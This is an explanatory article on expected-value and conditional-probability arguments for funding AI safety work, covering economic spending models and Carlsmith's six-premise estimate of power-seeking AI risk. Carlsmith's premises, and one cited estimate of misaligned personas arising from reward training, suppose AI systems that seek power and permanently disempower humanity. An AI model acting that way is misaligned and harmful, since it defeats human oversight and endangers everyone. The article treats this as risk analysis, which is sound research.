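# Expected-value arguments for AI safety work whose benefit depends on other conditions

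## What does it mean for safety work to pay off only under other conditions?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Part of the field deals with existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally permanent loss of most of the future's value. Work to prevent such a catastrophe nearly always helps only if other conditions hold. For example, a technique for controlling a very capable AI system brings no benefit if nobody builds such a system, if the technique fails, or if the companies that build the system ignore the technique. People who fund such work often defend it with an expected-value argument, which says that a small chance of preventing a catastrophe is worth paying for even though any one project will probably achieve nothing. The strength of this argument depends on the conditions, particularly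 on what happens to the world when one of them fails.

Alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to act as their designers and users intend, is an example. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith counts the problem as solved once somebody has built superintelligent AI agents (agents far better than any human expert at almost any cognitive task) and can safely use their main abilities without a loss of control. He warns that this is "very much not enough" to prevent a loss of control later. A rogue system may already be at large, or the developer with the solution may have too little of the world's power to stop more reckless developers. A good future also requires more than safety from rogue AI.

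### Expected value and conditional probability

The expected value of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's value times its probability. With *A* for the act and *o* for an outcome:

EV(*A*) = Σ P(*o*, given *A*) × V(*o*)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, which calls expected value "expected utility", gives the example of a walker who puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and must choose whether to carry an umbrella. If she carries it, she stays dry but encumbered whatever the weather, which is worth 5 to her. If she leaves it at home, she gets 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Carrying the umbrella has an expected value of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should carry it. Decision theorists call the weather in this example a *state* of the world, meaning something outside her control that, together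 with her act, determines the outcome.

The sizes of the values matter, as well as their order. Suppose the walker rates getting wet at 2, carrying the umbrella at 4 and walking free in the dry at 8. She still ranks the outcomes as before, but leaving the umbrella behind now has the higher expected value, 4.4 against 4. Similarly, an expected-value argument about catastrophes needs some estimate of how much worse extinction is than the other outcomes, as well as the judgment that it is the worst.

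On the prevailing account of how to pursue one's ends rationally, one should choose the act with the highest expected value, according to *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories. This account has difficulty with infinite values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. The probability of *B* given *A* is usually defined as the probability of both, divided by the probability of *A*. If it rains on 60 days in 100, and the wind blows hard on 30 of those 60, then the probability of strong wind given rain is 0.5, regardless of how windy the dry days are. So the probability of both rain and strong wind is the probability of rain times the probability of strong wind given rain, or 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. When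 several conditions must all hold, the probability multiplied in for each new condition must assume that the earlier ones hold.

### Necessary, sufficient and helpful conditions

A necessary condition is one that must hold for a result to occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of needing the key to open a locked front door without violence. A sufficient condition guarantees the result, and many necessary conditions are not sufficient. *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions* (Swartz 1997) begins with the example of air, which is necessary for human life. Air is not sufficient for human life, since many places with air have no people.

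On the textbook account, *B* is necessary for *A* exactly when *A* is sufficient for *B*. Suppose Audrey's friends will certainly celebrate if she wins the race. Their celebration then counts as a necessary condition of her winning, although it does nothing to help her win. So a necessary condition need not be a necessary means, which is something an agent can bring about that helps produce the goal.

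Other conditions, such as political will, make the result more likely without being necessary or sufficient for it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, has written that existential risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7% given the will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety, as Transformer reported in *No, alignment isn't solved*. Political will isn't sufficient, since a 7% risk would remain, and it isn't strictly necessary, since the world might avoid catastrophe by luck without it.

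The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed in 1965 that a cause is typically an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is sufficient but not necessary for the effect. A safety technique fits this description well. It prevents nothing alone, but it may be enough to avert a catastrophe if developers use it and the other necessary conditions hold. Those same conditions would not be enough without the technique. A catastrophe could also be averted in other ways. For example, Carlsmith describes how humanity might avoid the alignment problem by never building superintelligent agents, or handle it by building them and confining them to a few safe tasks.

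The word "necessary" is therefore ambiguous in discussions of safety work. Adoption by developers is necessary for a particular technique to bring its benefit, but not for avoiding a catastrophe, which might not have happened anyway. From here on, "condition" means an event or fact, other than the work itself, that must hold for the work to bring its benefit.

### Before, alongside and after

The conditions for safety work to pay off fall into three groups, according to whether they come before, alongside or after the work's success. This order is based on dependence and has little to do with dates, since researchers may finish a technique years before anyone builds the system that needs it.

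Safety work can pay off only if it is needed, which means that somebody has to build AI capable of causing a catastrophe, and that AI has to go wrong unless the work prevents it. Informed people disagree widely about how likely this is. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of AI-caused human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Transformer also describes a researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his safety job a month earlier because he thinks current strategies are enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by contrast, gives separate chances of catastrophe for three sources of misalignment. Its author, speaking in early 2024, gave 5–10% to scaling up pre-trained models alone, 10–15% to further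 training by reward that inadvertently favours misaligned personas, and 20–25% to heavy training by reward on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods.

These are personal judgements, not measurements, but they make a large difference to the expected-value calculation. If nothing else changed, Dalrymple's revision would make a given piece of alignment research worth roughly a seventh of what it was worth to him before.

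The benefit also depends on three more conditions, which people often treat as one. The problem must have a solution, this particular method must provide one, and developers must adopt it. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, told Transformer that a problem can be solvable without having been solved. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, separates solvability from adoption. He thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't produce it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer". *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* gives another reason to doubt adoption. Where no government enforces a safeguard, cautious companies adopt it and slow down while reckless ones carry on, so the systems that need the safeguard may not have it.

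*Paths and waystations in AI safety*, another of Carlsmith's essays, distinguishes the technical difficulty of the problem from how competently civilisation responds to it. Whether a solution exists is part of the technical difficulty, while whether developers use it is part of the response. A brilliant research team can help find a solution but may have very little influence over whether developers adopt it.

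Even if safety work succeeds, its value depends on no later disaster undoing it and on the future it protects being worth having. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* lists several ways things could still go badly with alignment solved, including misuse, mistreatment of AI systems that have interests of their own, the gradual loss of human influence, and moral error. On this view, any one of these could be catastrophic. One commenter replies that a superintelligence with adequate values would probably solve these problems itself, in which case they are hardly separate conditions. The disagreement depends largely on what "alignment" means. An AI that works out what is right and does it might well deal with the other problems, but one that does what people want might not. A further reply in the same discussion holds that almost all current research aims at the second kind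 of AI.

### The standard example

An example with made-up numbers shows how the conditions combine. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that a safety programme is needed, meaning that somebody builds dangerous AI and an existential catastrophe follows unless this programme prevents it. If the programme is needed, the chance that its method works is 0.1. If it is needed and its method works, the chance that developers adopt the method is 0.5. The programme therefore averts a catastrophe with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one in two hundred.

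| State of the world | Probability | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| No need for the programme | 0.900 | Safe | Safe |
| Need; the method fails | 0.090 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Need; the method works; developers would ignore it | 0.005 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Need; the method works; developers would adopt it | 0.005 | Catastrophe | Safe |

The programme raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 0.900 to 0.905. The table shows what developers *would* do with a working method because, if nobody runs the programme, they have no method to adopt or ignore.

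The programme's chance of making the difference is 0.005. This is the probability that the world avoids catastrophe with the work and would not have avoided it without the work. The 0.905 mostly reflects worlds that were safe all along. The chance that the research succeeds on its own terms is also a different number, since a method can work in a world that never needed it. And if somebody else would have produced the same method a few months later, in time to prevent the catastrophe, the programme makes no difference even though its method works and everybody uses it. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* raises this worry about funding research that AI companies have commercial reasons to do anyway. In the standard example, "need" already accounts for what everybody else would do.

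A condition that is helpful but not necessary changes one of these numbers. Suppose a new law would raise the chance of adoption from 0.5 to 0.8. The programme's chance of making the difference would then rise from 0.005 to 0.008.

The conditions that come after success affect the value of avoiding catastrophe, not the 0.005. That value, *V*, is the difference in value between the world in which the catastrophe is averted and the world in which it happens. The programme's expected benefit, before subtracting its cost, is 0.005*V*.

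### The proviso that failure does no harm

If every condition were certain to hold, the programme would be worth *V*. Uncertainty about the need reduces that to 0.1*V*, uncertainty about the method to 0.01*V*, and uncertainty about adoption to 0.005*V*. The expected benefit stays above zero as long as each probability does. So it is a mistake to argue that a technique is worthless because developers may not use it, unless it is certain that they won't.

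But this reasoning relies on an assumption about the states in which the programme makes no difference, namely that it really does make none. Stated in full, the proviso is:

> *Whenever one of the conditions fails, the world is no worse with the work than it would have been without it, leaving aside the money and labour spent.*

The table above has the proviso built in. In its first three rows, the outcome is the same with the programme as without it, and in the last row the programme's outcome is better. Decision theorists say that one act weakly dominates another when it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Under the proviso the programme weakly dominates doing nothing, cost aside, and nobody needs precise probabilities to see that it has some positive value. (Whether it has enough value to be worth its cost is another matter.)

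The proviso does not hold for the umbrella, because a walker who brings one on a dry day ends up with 5 instead of the 10 she would have had without it. She should carry the umbrella if the probability of rain is above 0.5 and leave it at home if the probability is below 0.5. When an act makes things worse if its condition fails, a low enough probability of that condition can make the act the wrong choice.

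The general formula covers both cases. Let *p* be the chance of making the difference, *G* the gain when that happens, and *H* the average harm the work does otherwise:

expected benefit = *p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *H*

If *H* is zero, the benefit is positive for any *p* above zero. At the standard example's *p* of 0.005, the benefit disappears once *H* reaches 1/199 of *G* (0.005/0.995). So the smaller the chance of making the difference, the less harm it takes to cancel the benefit. Critics of some safety work claim that it can do harm, for instance by suppressing early warning signs that would have moved governments to act.

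## How can expected value justify paying for safety work that may come to nothing?

A safety programme that does no harm when it fails is worth funding only if its chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, multiplied by the value of preventing it, exceeds the programme's cost. Dividing the cost by that value gives the cut-off probability. If the programme's chance is above the cut-off, it is worth funding even though it will probably achieve nothing.

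Economists price reductions in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount people will pay for small reductions in their own risk that together save one life on average. US agencies use roughly $10 million. At that rate, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. The programme in the standard example has a 0.005 probability of averting a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the programme is worth $50,000 to each person, or $17 trillion to the 340 million people of the United States. That total is larger than almost any research budget, even without counting future generations.

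But funders usually have to decide how much to spend, rather than whether to fund a single programme at a fixed price. The chance of success depends on the amount they spend.

### A model of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost activity to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He then asks how much spending a similar attitude to risk would justify to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone.

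His model has one typical person, who stands for the whole of society. This person has an income *y* for a period of *T* years and divides it between consumption, *c*, and spending on safety, *x*. At the end of the period a single risk of extinction either comes about or doesn't. The person chooses *x* to maximise

u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × *V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*

Here u(*c*) is the satisfaction, or utility, of consuming *c*, and δ(*x*) is the probability of extinction, which falls as *x* rises. *V* is the utility of the rest of the person's life if extinction doesn't happen. It corresponds to *V* in the standard example, except that it covers only people already alive. The discount factor β makes later utility count slightly less.

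At the best *x*, moving one more dollar from consumption to safety brings no net gain. The utility lost on that dollar equals the utility gained:

u′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β × *V*

The left side is the utility of the last dollar of consumption. On the right, −δ′(*x*) is the fall in risk that one more dollar of safety spending would buy. Economists call this the first-order condition. It becomes easier to read in shares of income. Let *s* be the share that goes to safety, *x*/*y*, so that *x*/*c* is *s*/(1 − *s*). Multiplying both sides of the condition by *x* and dividing by *c* × u′(*c*) gives

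*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ(*x*) × β*V*/(u′(*c*)*c*)

The first factor, η, measures the effectiveness of spending as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the risk, and the third is the value of the rest of a life, counted in years of consumption. Average consumption in the United States is about $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of it. Jones tries deliberately low numbers. If 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01% of its size, and the risk is 1%, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, and the best share is a little under 1.8% of income.

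That calculation holds effectiveness fixed, though the effect of another dollar surely depends on how many dollars society has already spent. So Jones assumes a particular curve:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−*kx*)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Unlimited spending would remove a fraction φ of it. The constant *k* (which Jones writes as α*N*) determines how quickly the removable risk falls as spending rises. Jones calculates *k* from ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending a whole year's GDP would remove. This gives *k* = −*T* ln(1 − ξ), which is roughly ξ*T* when ξ is small.

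| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Risk of extinction with no safety spending | 1% |
| φ | Fraction of that risk which spending could ever remove | 0.5 |
| ξ | Fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 0.5 |
| *T* | Years until the risk comes due | 10 |
| β | Discount factor for the whole period | 0.99¹⁰ |
| *V*/u′(*y*) | Value of a life today, in years of consumption | 180 |

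With income set to 1, the first-order condition is now e^(*ks*) = *k* × φδ₀β*V*/u′(*c*). Two shortcuts make it simple. For small budgets e^(*ks*) is close to 1 + *ks*, and consumption is close to income. Writing ξ*T* for *k*, the best share is then approximately

*s* ≈ *W* − 1/(ξ*T*)

where *W* = φδ₀β*V*/u′(*y*) is the willingness to pay, meaning the value of the lives at stake in the removable part of the risk, as a multiple of a year's income. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the risk comes due, so Jones lowers the value of a life to $7.5 million. After discounting, that is about 120 years of consumption. *W* is then 0.5 × 0.01 × 120 = 0.6, or 60% of a year's income. The term subtracted is 1/(0.5 × 10) = 0.2. The approximate answer is that society should spend 40% of its income on safety.

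The subtracted term is the most important one for work that may come to nothing. Even if people are willing to pay a great deal to remove a risk, it can be right to spend nothing when money does too little to remove it.

### The results

Forty per cent is far too large for the shortcuts to be accurate, because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last (Jones assumes that halving consumption makes a dollar four times as valuable) and each further dollar of safety spending removes less risk. Jones solves the full equation and gets 15.8% of GDP a year at the baseline. With half the initial risk the share is 8.3%, and with twice the risk it is 23.2%. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, the share is 5.9%.

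The best share falls if spending is either much less or much more effective. It drops to 7.2% if a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, and to 12.5% if a year's GDP would remove four fifths, because a smaller budget then already removes most of the risk that money can remove. Counting one future generation the size of the present one raises the share from 15.8% to 29.5%, though Jones leaves future people out of his main results.

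Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the removable fraction from 0 to 1, and ξ from 0 to 0.99. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and exactly zero in 33%. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reported that Jones puts the right figure at 1% or more of GDP, over $310 billion a year.

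The 8.1% figure is an average across runs, each of which finds the best share for someone who knows that run's inputs. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing those inputs. The best budget under that uncertainty may differ from the average, so 8.1% should not be read as a recommended budget.

Jones shows that, in the approximate version, the best share is zero when ξ*T* × *W* is below 1. At the baseline this product is 5 × 0.6 = 3. If any one of the initial risk, the removable fraction and ξ were five times smaller, the product would be 0.6, and the first dollar of safety spending would not be worth spending.

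### Adding adoption to the model

Jones's model has no separate term for adoption. Spending either removes risk or it doesn't, and φ and ξ implicitly include whether developers use the results. Adoption is easy to separate out, as in the extension below. Neither the extension nor its numbers come from Jones.

Let *a* be the probability that developers adopt what the spending produces. If they do, the risk is δ(*x*) as before. If they don't, it stays at δ₀. The overall risk is

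*a* × δ(*x*) + (1 − *a*) × δ₀ = (1 − *a*φ)δ₀ + *a*φδ₀e^(−*kx*)

This is the same curve with *a*φ in place of φ. Adoption simply multiplies the removable part of the risk. At the baseline, *k* is 10 × ln 2 = 6.93 and *W*, before rounding, is 0.61. Their product is 4.23, so the best share solves

e^(6.93*s*) = 4.23 × *a* × (1 − *s*)²

where (1 − *s*)² comes from the rising value of a dollar as consumption falls. With *a* = 1 the solution is Jones's 15.8%. With *a* = 0.5 it is 8.3%, the same as his answer for half the initial risk, because only the product of these numbers enters the equation.

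As *s* rises from zero, the left side of the equation starts at 1 and grows, while the right side starts at 4.23*a* and shrinks. The two sides can be equal at a positive *s* only if 4.23*a* is greater than 1, so spending stops when *a* falls to 1/4.23, or about 0.24. Under the rougher approximation, *s* ≈ 0.6*a* − 0.2, spending stops when *a* falls to one third.

| Probability of adoption | Best share of GDP, full equation | Best share of GDP, approximation |
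|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 12.7% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 2.7% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

As the condition becomes less likely to hold, the right amount of spending falls smoothly until it reaches zero. The expected benefit stays above zero as long as every probability does, but it can be too small to justify the spending. At *a* = 0.2, the first dollar has an expected benefit of about 85 cents (4.23 × 0.2), which is less than the dollar spent.

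The same reasoning applies to any other condition that multiplies the removable risk. Under the baseline assumptions, spending is justified only if the combined probability of these conditions is above 0.24. How to calculate that probability when the conditions depend on one another is a further problem. The extension also treats *a* as fixed, but a funder who thinks adoption is unlikely could spend money to make it more likely.

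### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

A figure in Jones's introduction gives reason to distrust the size of all these percentages. He estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth somewhat more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over the ten or twenty years before people face the risk, this is 5–10% of GDP a year, which is what they would pay to remove the risk completely. Removing part of the risk can't be worth more than removing all of it, but at the model's baseline people pay 15.8% a year for ten years, or 1.58 years' GDP in all, to reduce it by a third, from 1% to 0.67%.

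The discrepancy seems to come from the units. The model uses ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, which is why *T* appears in *k*, but only one year of lost consumption to calculate what people give up. Jones's August 2025 slides allow a simple check. They state that, at the baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, while a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person.

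If this reading is right, the calculation should charge for all ten years, which cuts the return on the first dollar from $4.23 to about 42 cents. The best share at the baseline is then zero, even if adoption is certain. The simulation average would fall too.

Spending can still be justified, but the case then depends more on the size of the risk. Jones calls his 1% risk conservative and cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The researchers were not asked about a single decade, so even 5% may be too high here. With a 5% risk in the coming decade, the other baseline inputs and the full cost, the best budget is 8.3% of GDP a year, and the cut-off for adoption is much stricter, at about 0.47. With either set of numbers, the best budget shrinks smoothly to zero as adoption becomes less likely.

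### A cost-benefit case for governments

A simpler calculation avoids the problem by counting the whole cost at the start. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade. They give no weight to future generations. They point out that many people reject the premise that the non-existence of future people would be an overwhelming loss, and that a government that accepted it would have to demand extreme sacrifices from present citizens.

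Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they estimate the risk of one from these three sources at about 1.85% over the next decade. They expect the package to lower this risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a world of fewer than 9 billion people, each American's risk of death would fall by at least five ninths of that reduction, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They assume that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discount it at 7% a year, the highest official rate. The result is $646 billion, about 80% of which goes to Americans alive today.

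So the package passes, and it would still break even if it cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points instead of 0.1. Suppose the 0.1-point cut depended on some further condition, such as the cooperation of other governments, and the package did nothing without it. To break even, the condition would need a probability of at least 0.62. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the effect, in which case a probability of about 0.12 would be enough.

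The argument for AI safety is weaker than it appears from the total, because AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the package. Most of the money goes to biodefence, which has a separate justification that doesn't rely on unprecedented events. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, and one estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. There is no such record for estimating the value of AI safety research, but the research also needs to achieve much less to justify its cost. Using the same values, $10 billion is well spent if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe in the decade by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. The estimate of 0.1 percentage points is for the whole package, so it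 doesn't show whether the AI part would achieve that reduction.

### Average and marginal value

People choosing a career face the same question on a smaller scale. One person considering a career in AI safety gave the whole research community a 10% chance of averting disaster in scenarios where AI would otherwise be misaligned and safety work could plausibly matter. They then divided that chance by the number of researchers expected in the field. With 1,000 researchers, for example, each one's share would be one in ten thousand. They concluded that only an unusual and confident set of beliefs could make such a career look unimportant, though much of the value they estimated came from future generations.

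The objection was that this division gives the average value of a researcher, while a newcomer needs to know the marginal value, or what one more researcher adds. A community of 500 would probably have much more than half the chance of a community of 1,000. Suppose the chance is 8% with 500 people and 10% with 1,000. Then the first 500 contribute eight percentage points and the next 500 only two. If returns keep diminishing exponentially at this rate, the next person to join adds about 0.000018 to the probability, less than a fifth of the average. The career-chooser accepted the point and added a correction for diminishing returns.

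The size of the correction depends on the shape of the curve. The critic preferred to estimate the effect of each doubling of the field's total effort, which might cut the risk by perhaps 5–10%. If effort is proportional to numbers, a person who joins 1,000 others then cuts the risk by 0.007–0.015%, which is close to the average of 0.01%. The marginal value can even exceed the average. A brilliant researcher might get nowhere alone but succeed in a large organisation, in which case the later recruits make the earlier ones useful. Another commenter thought the curve too irregular for anyone to write down.

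If a few researchers do most of the valuable work, the typical researcher achieves less than the mean. Someone who can't yet tell whether they will be one of those few should still use the mean to estimate the value of their own work, since they have some chance of being exceptional. But they shouldn't assume that the total value of the field's work grows in proportion to the number of researchers.

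The difference between marginal and average returns matters for every cut-off in this section. Jones correctly uses marginal returns, because his first-order condition compares the last dollar of safety spending with the last dollar of consumption. The break-even figures for the government package are averages over the whole package. A package can pass on average even if its last few billion dollars buy almost nothing, and an approach that fails on average may still contain a few projects well worth funding.

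### How well supported are the estimates of effectiveness?

All three calculations take the effectiveness of safety work as an input. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate by asking the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think this is plausible and say that a full defence would take more space. Jones sets both φ and ξ to 0.5, and in his simulations he varies them across almost every possible value. This acknowledges how uncertain the values are, but averaging across them does not provide evidence that the spending works.

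Commenting on Jones's paper in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari writes that it was clear what the money was spent on during the pandemic, but it is less clear what it would be spent on to reduce AI risk. He also doubts that one can separate spending on safety from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk affect both. If he is right, the cost of safety includes any benefits of AI that it delays, which Jones's model leaves out.

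Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly, and compares AI with asteroids. Asteroid-deflection technology is much better defined than anything available for AI, and a NASA mission showed in 2022 that it can work. She roughly estimates that the US spent about $3 billion to halve the risk from the asteroids that matter. Given how small that risk already was, this spending implies that the country valued each American life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of the figure in Jones's model. Her comparison is evidence of what governments will pay, but it doesn't show that they pay the right amount. She also expects countries to free-ride on each other's safety research. Worse, if the United States slowed its own AI development, other countries might take more risks, which would undo part of the spending's intended benefit.

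More recent models have not filled the gap. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in safety. But they mainly ask how much a planner acting for humanity would pay to avoid the risk, which is a willingness to pay, like Jones's *W*, and leaves open what the money would achieve. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, does model the research itself. An AI company divides its computing power among safety research, research on more capable systems, and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to start with. These gains follow from an assumption that safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger, and Gan describes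 the numbers as a scenario built from risk judgments.

Jones ends his slides by calling it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of US GDP. At $10 million a life, spending that sum once is worth it for Americans if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.003 percentage points. On his baseline curve, it would lower the risk by about 0.001 points, a third of that. But the curve could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and the first $100 billion might do far more than a curve calibrated to a whole year's GDP would suggest, because the best projects would presumably come first.

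## How should the probabilities of several conditions be combined?

The probability that several conditions all hold is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. This is the chain rule of probability. For three conditions:

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B*, given *A*) × P(*C*, given *A* and *B*)

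The rule comes from applying the definition of conditional probability twice, first to *A* and *B*, and then to *C* with "*A* and *B*" in place of *A*.

Counting shows why each probability has to be estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold. Take 20,000 equally likely futures for the programme in the standard example. The programme is needed in 2,000 of them, the method works in 200 of those 2,000, and developers adopt it in 100 of those 200. The programme therefore makes the difference in 100 of the 20,000 futures, a probability of 0.005. The 0.5 for adoption is the share of those 200 futures in which developers adopt the method, so what they do in the other 19,800 doesn't affect the answer.

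Funders often have evidence about all the futures when they need evidence about a particular subset. For example, a survey on whether AI companies will use good safety methods gives a probability over all 20,000 futures. But companies may be unusually reckless in the futures where the programme is needed, which is partly why it is needed there, and unusually careful in the futures where the method works.

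The chain rule gives the same product whatever order the conditions are in, so it makes sense to use the order that makes the probabilities easiest to estimate. For example, one could first estimate the probability that developers would adopt a method, and then the probability that it works given that they would adopt it. It is a mistake to estimate each probability without regard to the other conditions and then multiply.

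### Two equally likely worlds

Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless. In the careful world, companies give safety researchers plenty of access and take their advice. The method has a 0.18 chance of working there, and developers have a 0.9 chance of adopting a working method. In the careless world, the chances are 0.02 and 0.1. Within each world, the two events are independent.

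| | Careful world | Careless world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method works | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Developers adopt a working method | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.162 | 0.002 | 0.082 |

The probability that the method works and is adopted is 0.082, not the 0.05 that comes from multiplying the two averages, 0.1 and 0.5. The chain rule uses the chance of adoption given that the method works, which is higher than 0.5. A method is nine times as likely to work in the careful world, so learning that it works raises the probability of the careful world from 0.5 to 0.9. The chance of adoption is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the probability of both is 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.082.

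For two conditions, the error from multiplying the averages equals the covariance of their chances, which measures how far they rise and fall together from one world to another. With two equally likely worlds, the covariance is half the gap in one chance times half the gap in the other. Here that is 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.032, the difference between 0.082 and 0.05. If the chance of adoption were the same in both worlds, the covariance would be zero and multiplying the averages would give the right answer.

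If the chance of a need is 0.1 in both worlds, the programme's chance of making the difference is 0.0082. But the need probably differs as well, since careful companies fix more of their own problems. Let it be 0.02 in the careful world and 0.18 in the careless one, which still averages 0.1. The overall chance is then

0.5 × (0.02 × 0.18 × 0.9) + 0.5 × (0.18 × 0.02 × 0.1) = 0.0018

The programme now tends to succeed where the world needs it least. If there is a need, the world is careless with probability 0.9, so the method's chance of working falls from 0.1 to 0.036. Dependence between the conditions can therefore raise or lower the answer. The same three averages (0.1, 0.1 and 0.5) give 0.005 if the conditions are independent, 0.0082 in the first case and 0.0018 in the second.

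Given only the averages, the probability that all three conditions hold could be anywhere from zero to 0.1, the probability of the least likely one. This range matters for budgets because, on the baseline inputs of Jones's model and with his way of counting the cost, spending is justified only if the conditions that multiply the removable risk have a combined probability above 0.24. Suppose there are two such conditions, each with a probability of 0.5. If they are independent, their combined probability is 0.25 and the best budget is 0.6% of GDP. If they always hold together, the combined probability is 0.5 and the best budget is 8.3%. If they never hold together, the best budget is zero.

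### Carlsmith's six premises

A well-known attempt to multiply probabilities in this way concerns the need for safety work. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power for themselves will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. In May 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment published probabilities for the same premises from superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records.

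| Premise (each assumes those above it) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It is feasible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
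| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith thinks the fourth premise, a trillion dollars of damage, becomes much more likely once one assumes the second and third, because somebody is then probably building dangerous systems that are tempting to use. He also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. He gives the premise about the difficulty of safe AI 35% in this version and 40% in the longer one, because the shorter version does not assume strong incentives. Without them, a dangerous system is less likely to look worth deploying.

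The superforecasters' overall estimate is five times the product of their figures for the individual premises. Part of the gap may come from the same error as in the two-world example, applied to people instead of worlds. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.9 to each of two premises and another gives 0.1 to each. The group averages are 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.25, but the average of the forecasters' own products is 0.41. If people who find one premise likely tend to find the others likely too, multiplying the group's figures gives too low a result.

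Carlsmith asked readers not to put too much weight on his numbers. Low inputs gave a total of about 1% and high inputs about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. For comparison, someone who is now certain of the first two premises but keeps his other four numbers would get 10%.

Twelve reviewers of the report gave totals from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose total was the lowest, gave the third premise a probability of 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, gave the same two premises 75% and 95%. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He was among the reviewers who worried that arguments with many stages produce totals that are too low.

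### The multiple stage fallacy

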